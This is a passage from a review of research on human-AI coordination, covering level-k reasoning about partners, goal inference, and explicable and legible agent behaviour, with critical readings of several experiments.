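A simple way to apply level-k reasoning is to decide how deeply the person reasons and build an agent that reasons one level deeper. Two research groups built agents this way and found a benefit in simulation. When both groups tested their agents with live participants, only one found the benefit again.

### A game of matching goals

Yu and colleagues had a person and an agent move around an eight-by-eight grid with four goals. The person could reach only a blue star or a blue triangle, and the agent only a green star or a green triangle. The pair earned points if both reached the same shape within 20 moves, and nothing if they reached different shapes or collided. They moved at the same time and could see each other's positions but could not talk.

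A person who wants to match the agent has to work out where it is going. Yu and colleagues modelled this with Bayes' rule. The person's belief that the agent is heading for goal g, after seeing t moves, is

B(g) ∝ λ(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × π(a_t | s_t, g).

Here λ(g) is the probability the person gave to g before the agent moved, and π(a | s, g) is the probability that an agent heading for g would make move a from position s. The full formula also includes the probability that each move leads to the next position, but this probability is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

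Suppose the star is above the agent, the triangle is below it, and the person starts undecided. The probabilities that follow are made up for illustration.

| Agent's move | Probability if heading for the star | Probability if heading for the triangle | Belief in the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 |
| Up | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Up | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Down | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

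Each move multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, so the odds on the star go from 1 to 2, then to 6, then back to 1.5. A person who assumed the agent always took the shortest path would be certain of the star after one move and could not explain the third. Yu and colleagues therefore assumed that people expect others to stray from the shortest path as much as people do, and took π from an imitation model.

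To train that model, they had 190 people play 30 games each with one of three simple agents. They told participants which goal to reach, but both players reached the same shape in only 55 per cent of games and collided in about 16 per cent. The model correctly predicted 79 per cent of the moves of people whose data were not used to train it, compared with 45 per cent when assuming that people take the shortest path.

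Yu and colleagues then trained three agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. The agents differed only in their training partner:

- The self-play agent trained with a copy of itself.
- The first-order agent trained with the imitation model, which pursues a goal without regard to what the agent is doing.
- The second-order agent trained with a belief-forming partner, which watches the agent and updates its belief about the agent's goal with the formula above.

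### How many people must be watching

Yu and colleagues first paired each agent with each kind of simulated partner in 10,000 random layouts, leaving out those in which a player's two goals were very close together. The table shows the average reward.

| Simulated partner | Self-play agent | First-order agent | Second-order agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.6245 | 0.5250 | 0.6177 |
| Imitation model (forms no beliefs) | 0.4902 | 0.6334 | 0.5755 |
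| Belief-forming partner | 0.6411 | 0.6574 | 0.7675 |

Each partner did best with the agent that had trained for it. All three agents also scored highest with the belief-forming partner, which suggests that a partner who watches and adjusts helps almost any agent.

A designer does not know which kind of partner a stranger will be. If a share f of people form beliefs about the agent and the rest ignore it, the first-order and second-order agents have the same average score when

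0.7675f + 0.5755(1 − f) = 0.6574f + 0.6334(1 − f).

The second-order agent gains 0.1101 with each person who forms beliefs and loses 0.0579 with each person who does not, so it breaks even when the fraction of people who form beliefs is f = 0.0579/(0.1101 + 0.0579), or about 34 per cent. With a single stranger, it is the better choice if the stranger is more than about 34 per cent likely to form beliefs. The risky action in the coordinated attack game is similarly worth taking above a certain probability.

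The break-even share depends heavily on the task. Yu and colleagues also used a smaller, six-by-six version in which the two players moved in separate grids, so they could see each other's moves but could not collide or block each other. With a belief-forming partner, the second-order agent scored 0.7813 and the first-order agent 0.7268, a gain of only 0.0545 for the second-order agent. With a partner that formed no beliefs, the scores were 0.4552 and 0.7584, a loss of 0.3032. The break-even share therefore rises to about 85 per cent.

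### The test with people

In the main test, participants played 30 games with one agent and earned five cents for each match. Nobody told them which goal to choose. In their revised paper, Yu and colleagues report 400 participants and five agents, including two trained with varied populations of artificial partners and no human data. The second-order agent did best. Its lead over the first-order agent was significant (p = 0.0014) in the comparison of the three agents in the table, which was reported for 200 people. The second-order agent also did best in a separate test with 300 people in the smaller grids (p < 0.0001).

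The result in the smaller grids is more informative because the players could not get in each other's way, so the agent's moves mattered to the person only as clues to its goal. But if people were a mixture of the two simulated partners, the second-order agent would win there only if more than 85 per cent of them were belief-forming. That is possible, since the bonus gave everyone a reason to watch. But neither program may resemble people closely enough for that threshold to mean much.

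The first-order agent was also at a disadvantage because its model was based on records that couldn't show how people choose a goal in response to a partner, which a competent first-order model would have to predict. In the main grid, the records came from people who had been told where to go, and in the smaller grids they came from 200 people playing alone.

Yu and colleagues' records of the main test give some evidence of how well such a model might do. The imitation model with a randomly chosen goal predicted 61 per cent of participants' moves, and adding belief inference raised this to 73 per cent. Giving the model both players' earlier moves also improved its predictions, and belief inference still helped in nearly every case. But no participant played with an agent built on this richer first-order model, so we don't know how much it would have reduced the second-order agent's lead.

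### Poor readers and clear movements

The success of the second-order agent is puzzling because people are bad at inferring goals from movement. Yu and colleagues showed 200 people recorded paths in the smaller grid and asked which of two goals each player was heading for. The participants chose correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The belief model did not describe these guesses well either. It matched 58 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for a version that assumes shortest paths and 59 per cent for the assumption that people always guess correctly. The model was also overconfident. Its cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.75. If Yu and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, a forecast of 50 per cent for every guess would have had a lower loss of 0.69.

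The most likely explanation is that the agent did not move like the players in the recordings. The recorded paths were drawn at random from earlier play, and people often wander. The second-order agent had learned that it earned more when its partner could tell where it was going. In one layout, it started by moving up towards its star, and 10 of the 12 people who played with it also went to the star. The self-play agent moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same shape as the agent. In another layout, most of the agents waited until the person had shown a preference, and the self-play and second-order agents did about equally well. Yu and colleagues chose these layouts to illustrate the contrast, so the examples do not show how often it occurred.

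A further experiment supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues gave agents a bonus during training whenever a belief model would infer their goal correctly, then showed people paths of four to eight moves. People identified the goal more often when the agent had used the belief model based on human movement than the one based on shortest paths. A belief model can therefore describe poorly how people interpret ordinary paths and still lead the agent to choose paths that reveal its goal even to someone who infers goals poorly.

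This also means the test with people does not show that the agent needs the formula. An agent that picked a goal early and headed straight for it might be just as easy to follow. The self-play agent and the agents trained with varied partners were not built to do this, so beating them does not rule out that possibility.

### Predicting someone who is still learning

The imitation model assumes that a person's habits are fixed. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, studied a task in which people's choices change as they learn. Their agents use instance-based learning, a theory in which people choose by recalling similar cases from their own experience. The value of an option is a weighted average of the outcomes a person remembers:

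V = P₁u₁ + P₂u₂ + …, where Pᵢ is proportional to exp(Aᵢ/τ).

Here uᵢ is a remembered outcome and Aᵢ is its activation, meaning how easily the memory comes to mind. Activation is higher for recent and frequent experiences and for cases that resemble the present one, and it includes some random noise. The parameter τ controls how much the most active memories outweigh the others.

Suppose a medic has twice visited a room like the one on offer. The team rescued 80 people one trial ago and 40 four trials ago. With the theory's default settings and no noise, an experience from t trials ago has activation ln(t^−0.5), which is 0 for the recent visit and about −0.69 for the older one. With τ at about 0.35, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The medic therefore expects about 75 rescues, more than the plain average of 60.

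In the task, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. The rooms differ in size, distance from the entrance and fire intensity. If both choose the same room, the firefighter suppresses the fire and the medic can rescue more people, up to the number in the room. Seow and colleagues' payoff formulas give the following totals when both rooms have a fire of intensity 8 and are at distance 100.

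| | Both rooms large (size 600) | Both rooms small (size 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued if the two split up | 47 | 47 |
| Rescued if they go to the same room | 79 | 27 |

The best joint choice was to go to the same room on 30 of the 90 trials and to split up on another 30. On the remaining 30, one room was better for each player whatever the other did. Players did not know the formulas and had to learn from the results.

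Seow and colleagues built two kinds of agent. The simple agent learns how well each kind of room turns out when it picks it, and ignores its partner. The predicting agent learns the results of each combination of the two players' choices. Before each trial, it uses a simulated simple agent to predict which room its partner will choose, then picks the room that goes best with that choice. Afterwards, it adds the partner's real choice and the result to the simulated agent's memory. Seow and colleagues call the simple agent level 1 and the predicting agent level 2. In the numbering used for Yu and colleagues' agents, they would be level 0 and level 1, because the simple agent ignores its partner.

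In simulation, pairs of one simple agent and one predicting agent did best. Their advantage was clearest when the players needed to split up, smaller when they needed to stay together, and absent when one room was better regardless of the partner's choice. Two simple agents tend to go to the same attractive room. Two predicting agents can make the opposite mistake and both avoid that room, each leaving it to the other.

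### A benefit that disappeared

Seow and colleagues then recruited 240 people online and analysed data from the 194 who passed the attention checks and gave sensible answers to a questionnaire. Each person played the medic or the firefighter with one of four partners. Scores run from 0 for the worst joint choice on a trial to 1 for the best.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimal agent | 0.86 |
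| Simple agent | 0.65 |
| Predicting agent | 0.64 |
| Random agent | 0.54 |

The optimal agent's score shows plenty of room for improvement, but the predicting agent did no better than the simple agent. Its estimated difference from the simple agent was −0.009 (p = 0.246; 95 per cent interval about −0.025 to 0.007). The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis treated all 17,460 trials as separate observations although each person contributed 90 of them. The analysis also estimated one difference for all three types of trial, which could dilute an advantage confined to the trials where players needed to split up.

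Seow and colleagues hid each partner's choices from participants to keep the participants' behaviour as close as possible to that of the simple agent that the predicting agent assumed. Participants were practically playing a single-player game, so the experiment tested whether an agent could predict a person, not whether it gained from modelling what the person expected of it. In the terms used for the fire task, the predicting agent had a first-order model.

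The simulated simple agent did not predict people's choices very well. With default settings, it matched them at most 65 per cent of the time, and reached that level only at the end of the experiment. When Seow and colleagues fitted the settings to each person separately, the match rose to 80 per cent by the fifth of 30 blocks of trials. But they measured this on the same choices they had used to fit the settings, so accuracy with a new person would probably be lower.

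Predicting the partner correctly 65 per cent of the time should still have helped. When the players need to split up, an agent that knew the payoffs and predicted this well would choose the right room 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random choice. Poor prediction may therefore be only part of the explanation. The agent also had to learn the payoffs of joint choices from the same 90 trials, and if it misjudged them, it could choose badly even when it predicted its partner correctly.

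To test whether better predictions would have helped, Seow and colleagues replayed the recorded choices with agents that used the fitted settings. The fitted predicting agent did better than the default version on trials where players needed to split up, and its advantage grew over the trials. However, the settings had been fitted to the same choices the agent then had to predict.

Replay is also less reliable here than in the coordinated attack game, because participants saw the result of each trial, and a different agent would have changed what they learned. Seow and colleagues acknowledge this. Their replay shows that better predictions could be useful, but it does not show that an agent could make them in time to help a new partner.

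They also suggest that people may have thought about their partner despite having no direct information about it. If a participant left the more attractive room to the partner and the predicting agent did the same, both would end up in the less attractive room.

### Why the two results differ

In Yu and colleagues' game, the agent could influence the person. If it headed clearly for the star, the person could follow and so fulfil the agent's expectation. The players also had up to 20 moves to correct a misunderstanding. In the rescue task, the agent's choice could not affect the person's choice on the same trial, so the agent could gain only by predicting that choice correctly.

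The agents also started with different amounts of information. Yu and colleagues trained their imitation model on about 136,000 decisions that people had made in the same game. Seow and colleagues used default settings from a general theory and collected no data on their task before the experiment. Yu and colleagues' agents also trained with the real payoffs, which Seow and colleagues' agents had to discover.

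Any of these differences could explain the contrasting results, and neither experiment separates them. Showing participants their partner's choices in the rescue task, or hiding the agent in the matching game, would help. If the second-order agent lost its lead when people could not see it, that would be good evidence that the lead came from influencing their beliefs.

Seow and colleagues' null result is therefore weak evidence against second-order models, because their agent did not have one. It is stronger evidence that a partner model that works well with copies of itself may be too inaccurate to help with people. A second-order model can also change how people behave without improving the result much. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) found that 30 people gave more informative examples to an agent that modelled what they thought it had learned, but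 their lessons were not significantly shorter.

### When the agent assumes too much reasoning

Yu and colleagues' second-order agent did badly with partners that were not watching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) had already studied this kind of mistake in general, theoretical terms. They considered a robot that learns what a person wants by watching them. A literal person simply pursues the goal, while a teaching person chooses actions that reveal it, and the robot has to decide which kind it is watching.

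In their example, the robot knows that it may use the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, but a teaching person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A robot that expects a literal person lowers that probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, while a robot that expects teaching concludes that grass is forbidden. If grass is allowed and the person is literal, the person will take the pavement half the time, and the robot that expects teaching will then be certain, wrongly, that grass is forbidden.

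Milli and Dragan proved that the order of the payoffs is the same in every game where the two players share a payoff. Let H₀ be a literal person and R₀ the robot that responds best to one. Let H₁ be a person who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step follows from the definition of H₁. The payoff is therefore lowest when the robot assumes the person reasons more than they do.

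If we treat the belief-forming partner as H₁ and the second-order agent as R₁, Yu and colleagues' scores in the main grid follow this order: 0.7675, 0.6574, 0.6334 and 0.5755. In the smaller grids, the middle two are reversed (0.7268 and 0.7584). This can happen because the belief-forming partner responds to an imitation of human movement, not to the first-order agent, so it won't necessarily do better with that agent. The agent that assumes too much reasoning in its partner still scores lowest, at 0.4552.

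The theorem supports the cautious robot only if the designer wants the best worst case. It does not establish which wrong assumption lowers the score more, relative to the right one. In the main grid, wrongly assuming that the partner forms beliefs lowers the score by 0.0579 (0.6334 − 0.5755), while wrongly assuming that it forms none lowers the score by 0.1101 (0.7675 − 0.6574). A designer who thinks both kinds of partner equally likely should therefore choose the second-order agent, although it has the lowest worst-case score. In the smaller grids, the same designer should choose the first-order agent, because the reductions there are 0.3032 and 0.0545, respectively.

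Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some played only for points, while others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The robots had to work out which colours were safe.

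With simulated teachers, the robot that expected teaching was more accurate than the literal robot, as the theory predicts. With real people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant. The rescue task also showed a benefit with simulated partners but not with people.

One reason is that people differed. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the participants asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. But the robot that expected teaching was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways the mixture did not capture.

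Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. Milli and Dragan show why with an example of nine observations, in which a person with one of two goals makes one of three moves. One model predicts the observed moves better, giving them four times the probability that the other does. Yet when the robot infers goals from moves, the better predictor gives the true goals a probability of 0.125, while the other model gives them 0.148. The models differ on a move that people make under both goals, and the worse predictor happens to link that move more strongly to the goal that usually produced it. An agent that needs to know what a person wants or believes therefore cannot rely on a model just because it predicts actions well.

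A wrong model can also lead to good decisions. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot car that had to merge in front of a human driver. The robot's model represented the driver as pursuing certain aims and responding to the robot's plan. When the researchers made the simulated driver aggressive, the model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down, so the robot merged. This error partly compensated for another, which was that the robot planned only a few steps ahead. With such short planning, an accurate prediction would have made it hang back and receive less reward over the whole drive.

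The same simulations suggest that a model of the person's reasoning helps when the training data lack examples of the behaviour the agent needs to predict. A neural network that learned only from observed driving never learned that it could merge in front of the person, because its data contained no examples of a driver making room. The model with built-in assumptions about the driver's aims could infer this from much milder interactions. No people took part, and Swamy and colleagues warn that the outcome depended on this particular task and planner.

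### Matching the partner's depth

Recent work with language models shows that a mismatch in reasoning depth can badly affect coordination between programs. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built agents that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 and paired them in several tasks. In the simplest task, two agents repeatedly choose A or B and earn 5 points each whenever their choices differ. Mu and colleagues started every game with both agents on the same option, so one had to switch while the other stayed.

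After a failed round, a level-0 agent switches. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Agents one level apart therefore succeed immediately, while agents at the same level, or two levels apart, keep making the same choice as each other. The table also shows results for a grid where the agents had to pass each other and for Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen.

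| Levels of the two agents | Points in the A/B game (maximum 75) | Steps to finish the grid (limit 30) | Steps to deliver a soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 48.9 |

A level-2 agent does no better here than a level-0 agent if its partner is at level 0. Reasoning more deeply helps only when it puts the agent one level above or below its partner.

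Mu and colleagues' solution is an agent that estimates its partner's level during the game. It keeps a hypothetical partner for each of the three levels, counts the wrong predictions each one makes, and responds to the one with the fewest. In the A/B game, this agent scored 75 points with partners at levels 0 and 2, and 70 with a partner at level 1, so it lost only one round. But two such agents scored 0 together, because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. A version that chose among the hypothetical partners at random, favouring those with fewer errors, scored about 68 when paired with itself.

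The method may be less useful with people. The simulated agents always reasoned to a fixed depth and behaved very consistently, and every task heavily penalized two agents for making the same choice. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the agents' choices more random, two level-0 agents scored 40.5 instead of 0, while agents at levels 1 and 2 scored 46.5 instead of 75. People behave more like these noisier agents than like the consistent ones. The method also needs several rounds with the same partner, so it cannot help in games where each player chooses once, such as the coordinated attack game.

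In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train an agent at each level with adaptive partners from the level below, so that it gets used to partners whose behaviour changes in response to its own. Their agent did better than standard methods when paired with unfamiliar adaptive partners in a version of Overcooked that neither player can complete alone.

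## Meeting or correcting the person's picture of the agent

An agent that has modelled what a person expects of it must still decide whether to do what the person expects, behave so that its goal is easy to infer, or try to correct the expectation. Each can take time or effort, and doing what the person expects can be dangerous if the person has misunderstood the task.

### Doing what the person expects

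Explicable behaviour is behaviour that fits what the observer expects of the agent. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, treated it as a trade between efficiency and familiarity. A person has given a robot a goal, and the robot looks for the plan π that minimizes

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π_H).

Here π_H is the plan the person expects, dist measures how far the robot's plan departs from it, and α sets how heavily that distance counts against the plan's cost. If several plans would seem normal to the person, later work such as *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) measures the distance to the closest one.

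In an example from Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot has to darken a room that is too bright. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort. The numbers below are made up for illustration and assume that the person expects the robot to use the switch.

| Plan | Cost | Distance | Total if α = 0.2 | Total if α = 0.6 | Total if α = 1.5 |
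|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the bulbs | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 11 |
| Adjust the blinds | 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Switch off the lights | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The robot breaks the bulbs if α is below 0.4, adjusts the blinds if α is between 0.4 and 1, and uses the switch if α is above 1. In this case the person's expectation also makes up for a gap in the robot's cost function, which leaves out the price of the bulbs.

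The robot cannot observe π_H, so Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues estimated the distance from people's reactions. They asked people to label each action in a plan with the task it seemed to serve. One of their measures of explicability is the share of actions that received a label. Suppose a rover drives to a box, loads it, and moves to a neighbouring square. A viewer may think it is going there to look at something. If it then drives straight back, the viewer cannot explain the return and leaves it unlabelled. If that is the only unlabelled action in a plan of eight, the plan's explicability is 7/8. A statistical model trained on these labels can predict how people would label a new plan. The robot therefore needs only a prediction of which actions people would find puzzling, rather than a full model of what they believe.

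Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, extended the idea to settings where chance affects what happens, so that both the agent's behaviour and the person's expectation are probability distributions over possible courses of events. Their agent maximizes

expected task reward − λ × D(agent's distribution ‖ person's distribution),

where λ plays the part of α and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the person thinks the agent equally likely to go left or right, always going left gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. If the person gave going left a probability of only 1 per cent, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.61. The penalty is therefore largest for behaviour that the person had almost ruled out.

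To learn the person's distribution, the agent shows them pairs of short clips of its behaviour and asks which clip in each pair they expect more. It then fits a score to each action so that the person is more likely to choose clips with higher total scores. This score combines what the person believes about the world with what they would want the agent to do, and the agent never has to separate the two.

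### When the expectation is wrong

Gong and Zhang tested the method with simulated observers who misunderstood the task. In two of their navigation problems, the observer believed that the agent would slip on ice and cross sand easily, so it expected the agent to take the sandy route. The agent was actually good on ice. In one problem it could easily get stuck in the sand, and in the other it could cross it with some penalty. The table shows the average reward over 100 runs, with 100 points for reaching the goal.

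| What the agent follows | Sand can trap it | Sand is only slower |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 94.5 | 93.3 |
| The observer's expectations only | −50.8 | 26.5 |
| Both, by multiplying the two sets of action probabilities | −178.8 | 90.1 |
| Both, by explicable policy search | 96.8 | 92.4 |

Explicable policy search took the sandy route only where this was safe, giving up about one point of reward to do so. The agent that multiplied probabilities did nearly as well where the sand was safe, but failed badly where it could get trapped. Gong and Zhang explain this failure with an example in which the task favours one action by 0.9 to 0.1 and the observer's expectations favour the other by the same amount. Multiplying these probabilities gives even odds, so the agent has no basis for choosing between the two actions.

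The poor results of the agent that followed only expectations are harder to interpret. It did worst in three of the four test problems, all but the one with the trap, and Gong and Zhang attribute this to the difficulty of learning when rewards are rare or delayed. They also chose λ by hand to bring out the differences between the methods, so a designer who had to set it in advance might get worse results.

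Real people had a similar misunderstanding in the driving experiment. The car in front of a self-driving car suddenly slows down on a sleety road, where braking works poorly. Of 14 people who helped to train the agents, 12 expected the self-driving car to slow down effectively anyway. The agent trained only on such expectations braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. The agent trained only on the task reward changed lanes at once. With explicable policy search, the car braked first and then changed lanes.

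Eleven new participants watched all three and rated them from 1 to 10. Explicable policy search averaged 7.6, the car that only braked 5.9, and the car that changed lanes at once 5.0. The three averages differed significantly (p = 0.037), but with so few people, the lead of explicable policy search over the braking car is uncertain. A simple test of that gap, based on the published standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.1. Although participants had been told about the sleet, they rated the dangerous car that only braked slightly higher on average than the one that changed lanes to avoid the danger, so high ratings for expected behaviour are poor evidence that the behaviour is safe.

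*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) later added a limit on safety risk, both during and after learning, so the designer no longer has to rely on λ alone to keep the agent from following a dangerous expectation.

Gong and Zhang's observers only watched, so the experiment could not show whether explicable behaviour helps a person who has to act alongside the agent. Gong and Zhang also assumed that watching the agent does not change the person's mistaken belief. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) drops that assumption and compares each action with what the person would expect after seeing the earlier ones. If a robot takes a surprising turn, for example, the person may expect it to continue along the new route, so returning to the original one would surprise them again. The survey *Explicability?* (2018) suggests that people may need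 explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks. In that case, explicable behaviour matters most when they have just met the agent.

### Making the goal easy to read

A person who does not know the agent's goal has no basis for expecting a particular plan, but legible behaviour lets them work out the goal early. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts legible behaviour with predictable behaviour, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, usually the most efficient path.

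Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side. The straight path is predictable but says little about which cup the arm will take until the end. A path that swings out to one side is longer, but reveals the goal sooner. The usual measure of legibility is a weighted average of the probability that an observer gives to the true goal during the movement:

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | movement up to t) / Σ f(t).

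The weights f(t) are larger for earlier moments. The comparison of the two paths below uses four moments, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, and made-up probabilities.

| Path | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Curved | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

More legible motion can therefore be less predictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) adds that a robot whose goal is obvious may still surprise people by moving jerkily or suddenly changing its plan.

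Exaggeration also has diminishing returns. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 20 people controlled a robot jointly with a program that guessed their goal and showed its guess through the robot's motion. They gave significantly less input when the motion was legible than when it was not. The stronger of two legibility settings did not reduce their input further, and they rated collaboration similarly under both. Some participants found the stronger setting too assertive.

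A legible agent can also lead a person to a better plan. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, tested this in a maze where a person and an agent had to trap one of two moving targets by approaching it from both sides. People found it hard to tell which target was the better choice, because one that looked closer might have an escape route. Only the agent knew how the targets would move. Neither player could turn back, so they had to settle on the same target early.

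Nakahashi and Yamada compared three agents:

- The supportive agent assumed that the person would not change targets, guessed which one the person was chasing and helped to catch it.
- The explicit guidance agent showed the person the best target on the screen.
- The implicit guidance agent assumed that the person would infer its target from its movements and might switch to it.

The implicit guidance agent used the same kind of Bayesian belief model as Yu and colleagues' second-order agent. From its starting point, the middle path was the shortest way to either target, while a detour to either side showed which target the agent was heading for. A detour took a few more steps but could save the person from a hopeless chase.

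Nakahashi and Yamada recruited 100 people online in Japan and kept the data from 97. Each participant did five tasks with each agent. Participants caught the best target significantly more often with either kind of guidance than with the supportive agent, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. They felt significantly more in control with implicit than with explicit guidance. They also found explicit guidance harder to work with, which Nakahashi and Yamada attributed to the extra information on the screen.

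Participants rated how easily they could find each agent's target, and the ratings were similar for all three agents (p = 0.167). This does not fit well with the idea that people read the agent's goal. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people did not think of the guidance as the agent's intention. They may simply have followed the agent's lead.

The comparison with the supportive agent also combines two differences, because the implicit guidance agent both aimed for the best target and took detours to show it. Testing an agent that aimed for the best target along the middle path, without any message, would have shown how much the detours added. The explicit guidance agent did about as well without a model of how people interpret movement. When an agent can show its goal directly, the main benefit of the belief model may therefore be that people feel less controlled. The maze was unusually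 easy to read, with only two targets and a few clearly different paths.

### Correcting what the person believes

An agent can also act on its own best plan and explain it. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) treats explaining and conforming to expectations as two ends of a scale. The closer the robot's plan is to what the person expects, the less the robot has to explain, but the worse the plan is compared with its best one. An agent with a busy partner may prefer a worse plan that needs less explanation, while one whose partner has a dangerous misconception should explain.

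Callaghan and colleagues studied a misconception about what the agent knows. Their participants taught a rule to an artificial learner by sorting cards into two bins and stopped when they thought the learner had understood. A teacher who overestimates what the learner knows will choose unhelpful examples or stop too soon.

Each rule uses one of four features: colour, fill, number or shape. Each feature has three values. One value belongs in the first bin, one in the second, and the third in either. For example, red cards might go in the first bin, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. There are six ways to assign the values for each feature, so the learner starts with 24 possible rules.

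Suppose the teacher puts a card with one solid red diamond in the first bin. This excludes every rule that would send red, solid, single or diamond cards to the second bin, which leaves 16 rules. Putting an identical card in the same bin teaches the learner nothing. Another red card with a different fill, number and shape excludes six more rules, the ones that would send cards with its fill, number or shape to the second bin. But a teacher who is thinking about colour may believe that the first card was enough to show where red cards go.

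Callaghan and colleagues modelled two habits of this kind. Under the representativeness heuristic, teachers keep choosing cards that look typical of the rule and neglect those that would exclude other rules. Under confirmation bias, teachers expect the learner's comments to be about the rule they themselves have in mind.

The learner follows the teacher's beliefs with an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that cannot see the true state of the world and updates its beliefs from what it observes. In an I-POMDP, the state also includes models of the other agent, which may in turn contain models of the first one. Here the nesting has three layers:

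1. The learner has beliefs about which rule is correct.
2. It considers several models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly the teacher relies on each habit.
3. Each teacher model contains an estimate of what the learner believes about the rule.

After each card, the learner gives more weight to the teacher models that predicted it. It then compares its own beliefs with those the teacher probably attributes to it. For example, the learner might put the probability that the rule is about colour at 0.4, while under the most likely teacher model, the teacher thinks the learner puts it at 0.9. If the gap is large enough after allowing for how likely each teacher model is, the learner tells the teacher that the rule seems to be about colour but could still be about shape. Otherwise it makes a single statement about something it is unsure of. Callaghan and colleagues used the I-POMDP framework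 only to track beliefs, which avoided the extremely demanding task of solving the I-POMDP to find the best long-term plan.

In simulation, the learner identified the kind of teacher it had. It gave the true model a probability of 0.99 when the teacher had the two habits and 0.9 when the teacher did not. This was an easy test because the true model was among those the learner was considering.

### What the human teachers did

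Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, each of whom taught three learners in person. The two comparison learners had no model of the teacher and could report only their own uncertainty. They too sometimes made two statements at once, to keep the amount of feedback similar. One did this whenever the second-order model would have, and the other did it at random times. This design separates the effect of the statements' content from the effect of their timing.

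Both the timing and the content of the feedback mattered. After two-statement feedback, people chose significantly more informative cards with the second-order learner than with either of the others (p < 0.0025 and p < 0.003). After one-statement feedback, which had the same form for all three learners, people chose more informative cards with the two that used the second-order model's timing than with the one that spoke at random times. Callaghan and colleagues measured informativeness relative to the best card available at that point, so people were not penalized late in a lesson, when little remained to be learned.

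The gains in efficiency were much weaker. The number of cards people placed before the lesson ended did not differ significantly across the three learners (p < 0.082), although a direct comparison favoured the second-order learner over the one with matched timing (p < 0.044). With this many measures, one such result could easily be due to chance. People placed about the same number of unnecessary cards after the learner had understood, and spent about the same time on each card and each lesson, whichever learner they had.

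Only one of the six ratings, the usefulness of the feedback, differed significantly. It was 3.62 for the second-order learner and 3.14 for each of the other two. Participants were no more confident that they understood what the second-order learner knew, and many found the three learners equally easy to teach or could not tell them apart. If the model helped people to teach, they largely did not notice. Callaghan and colleagues think the task was too simple for the better examples to save much time.

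They included no learner with a first-order model, arguing that it would add nothing because the teacher always knows the rule. But a simpler learner could also have corrected the teacher by displaying the rules that were still possible after each card, without estimating what the teacher thought it knew. Testing such a learner as a comparison would show whether the benefit comes from the nested model or from showing the teacher which rules the learner has yet to exclude. A full list is practical with 24 rules, but it would soon become too long in a larger task, where a model that identifies the teacher's likely mistake should be more useful.

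### Better impressions without better results

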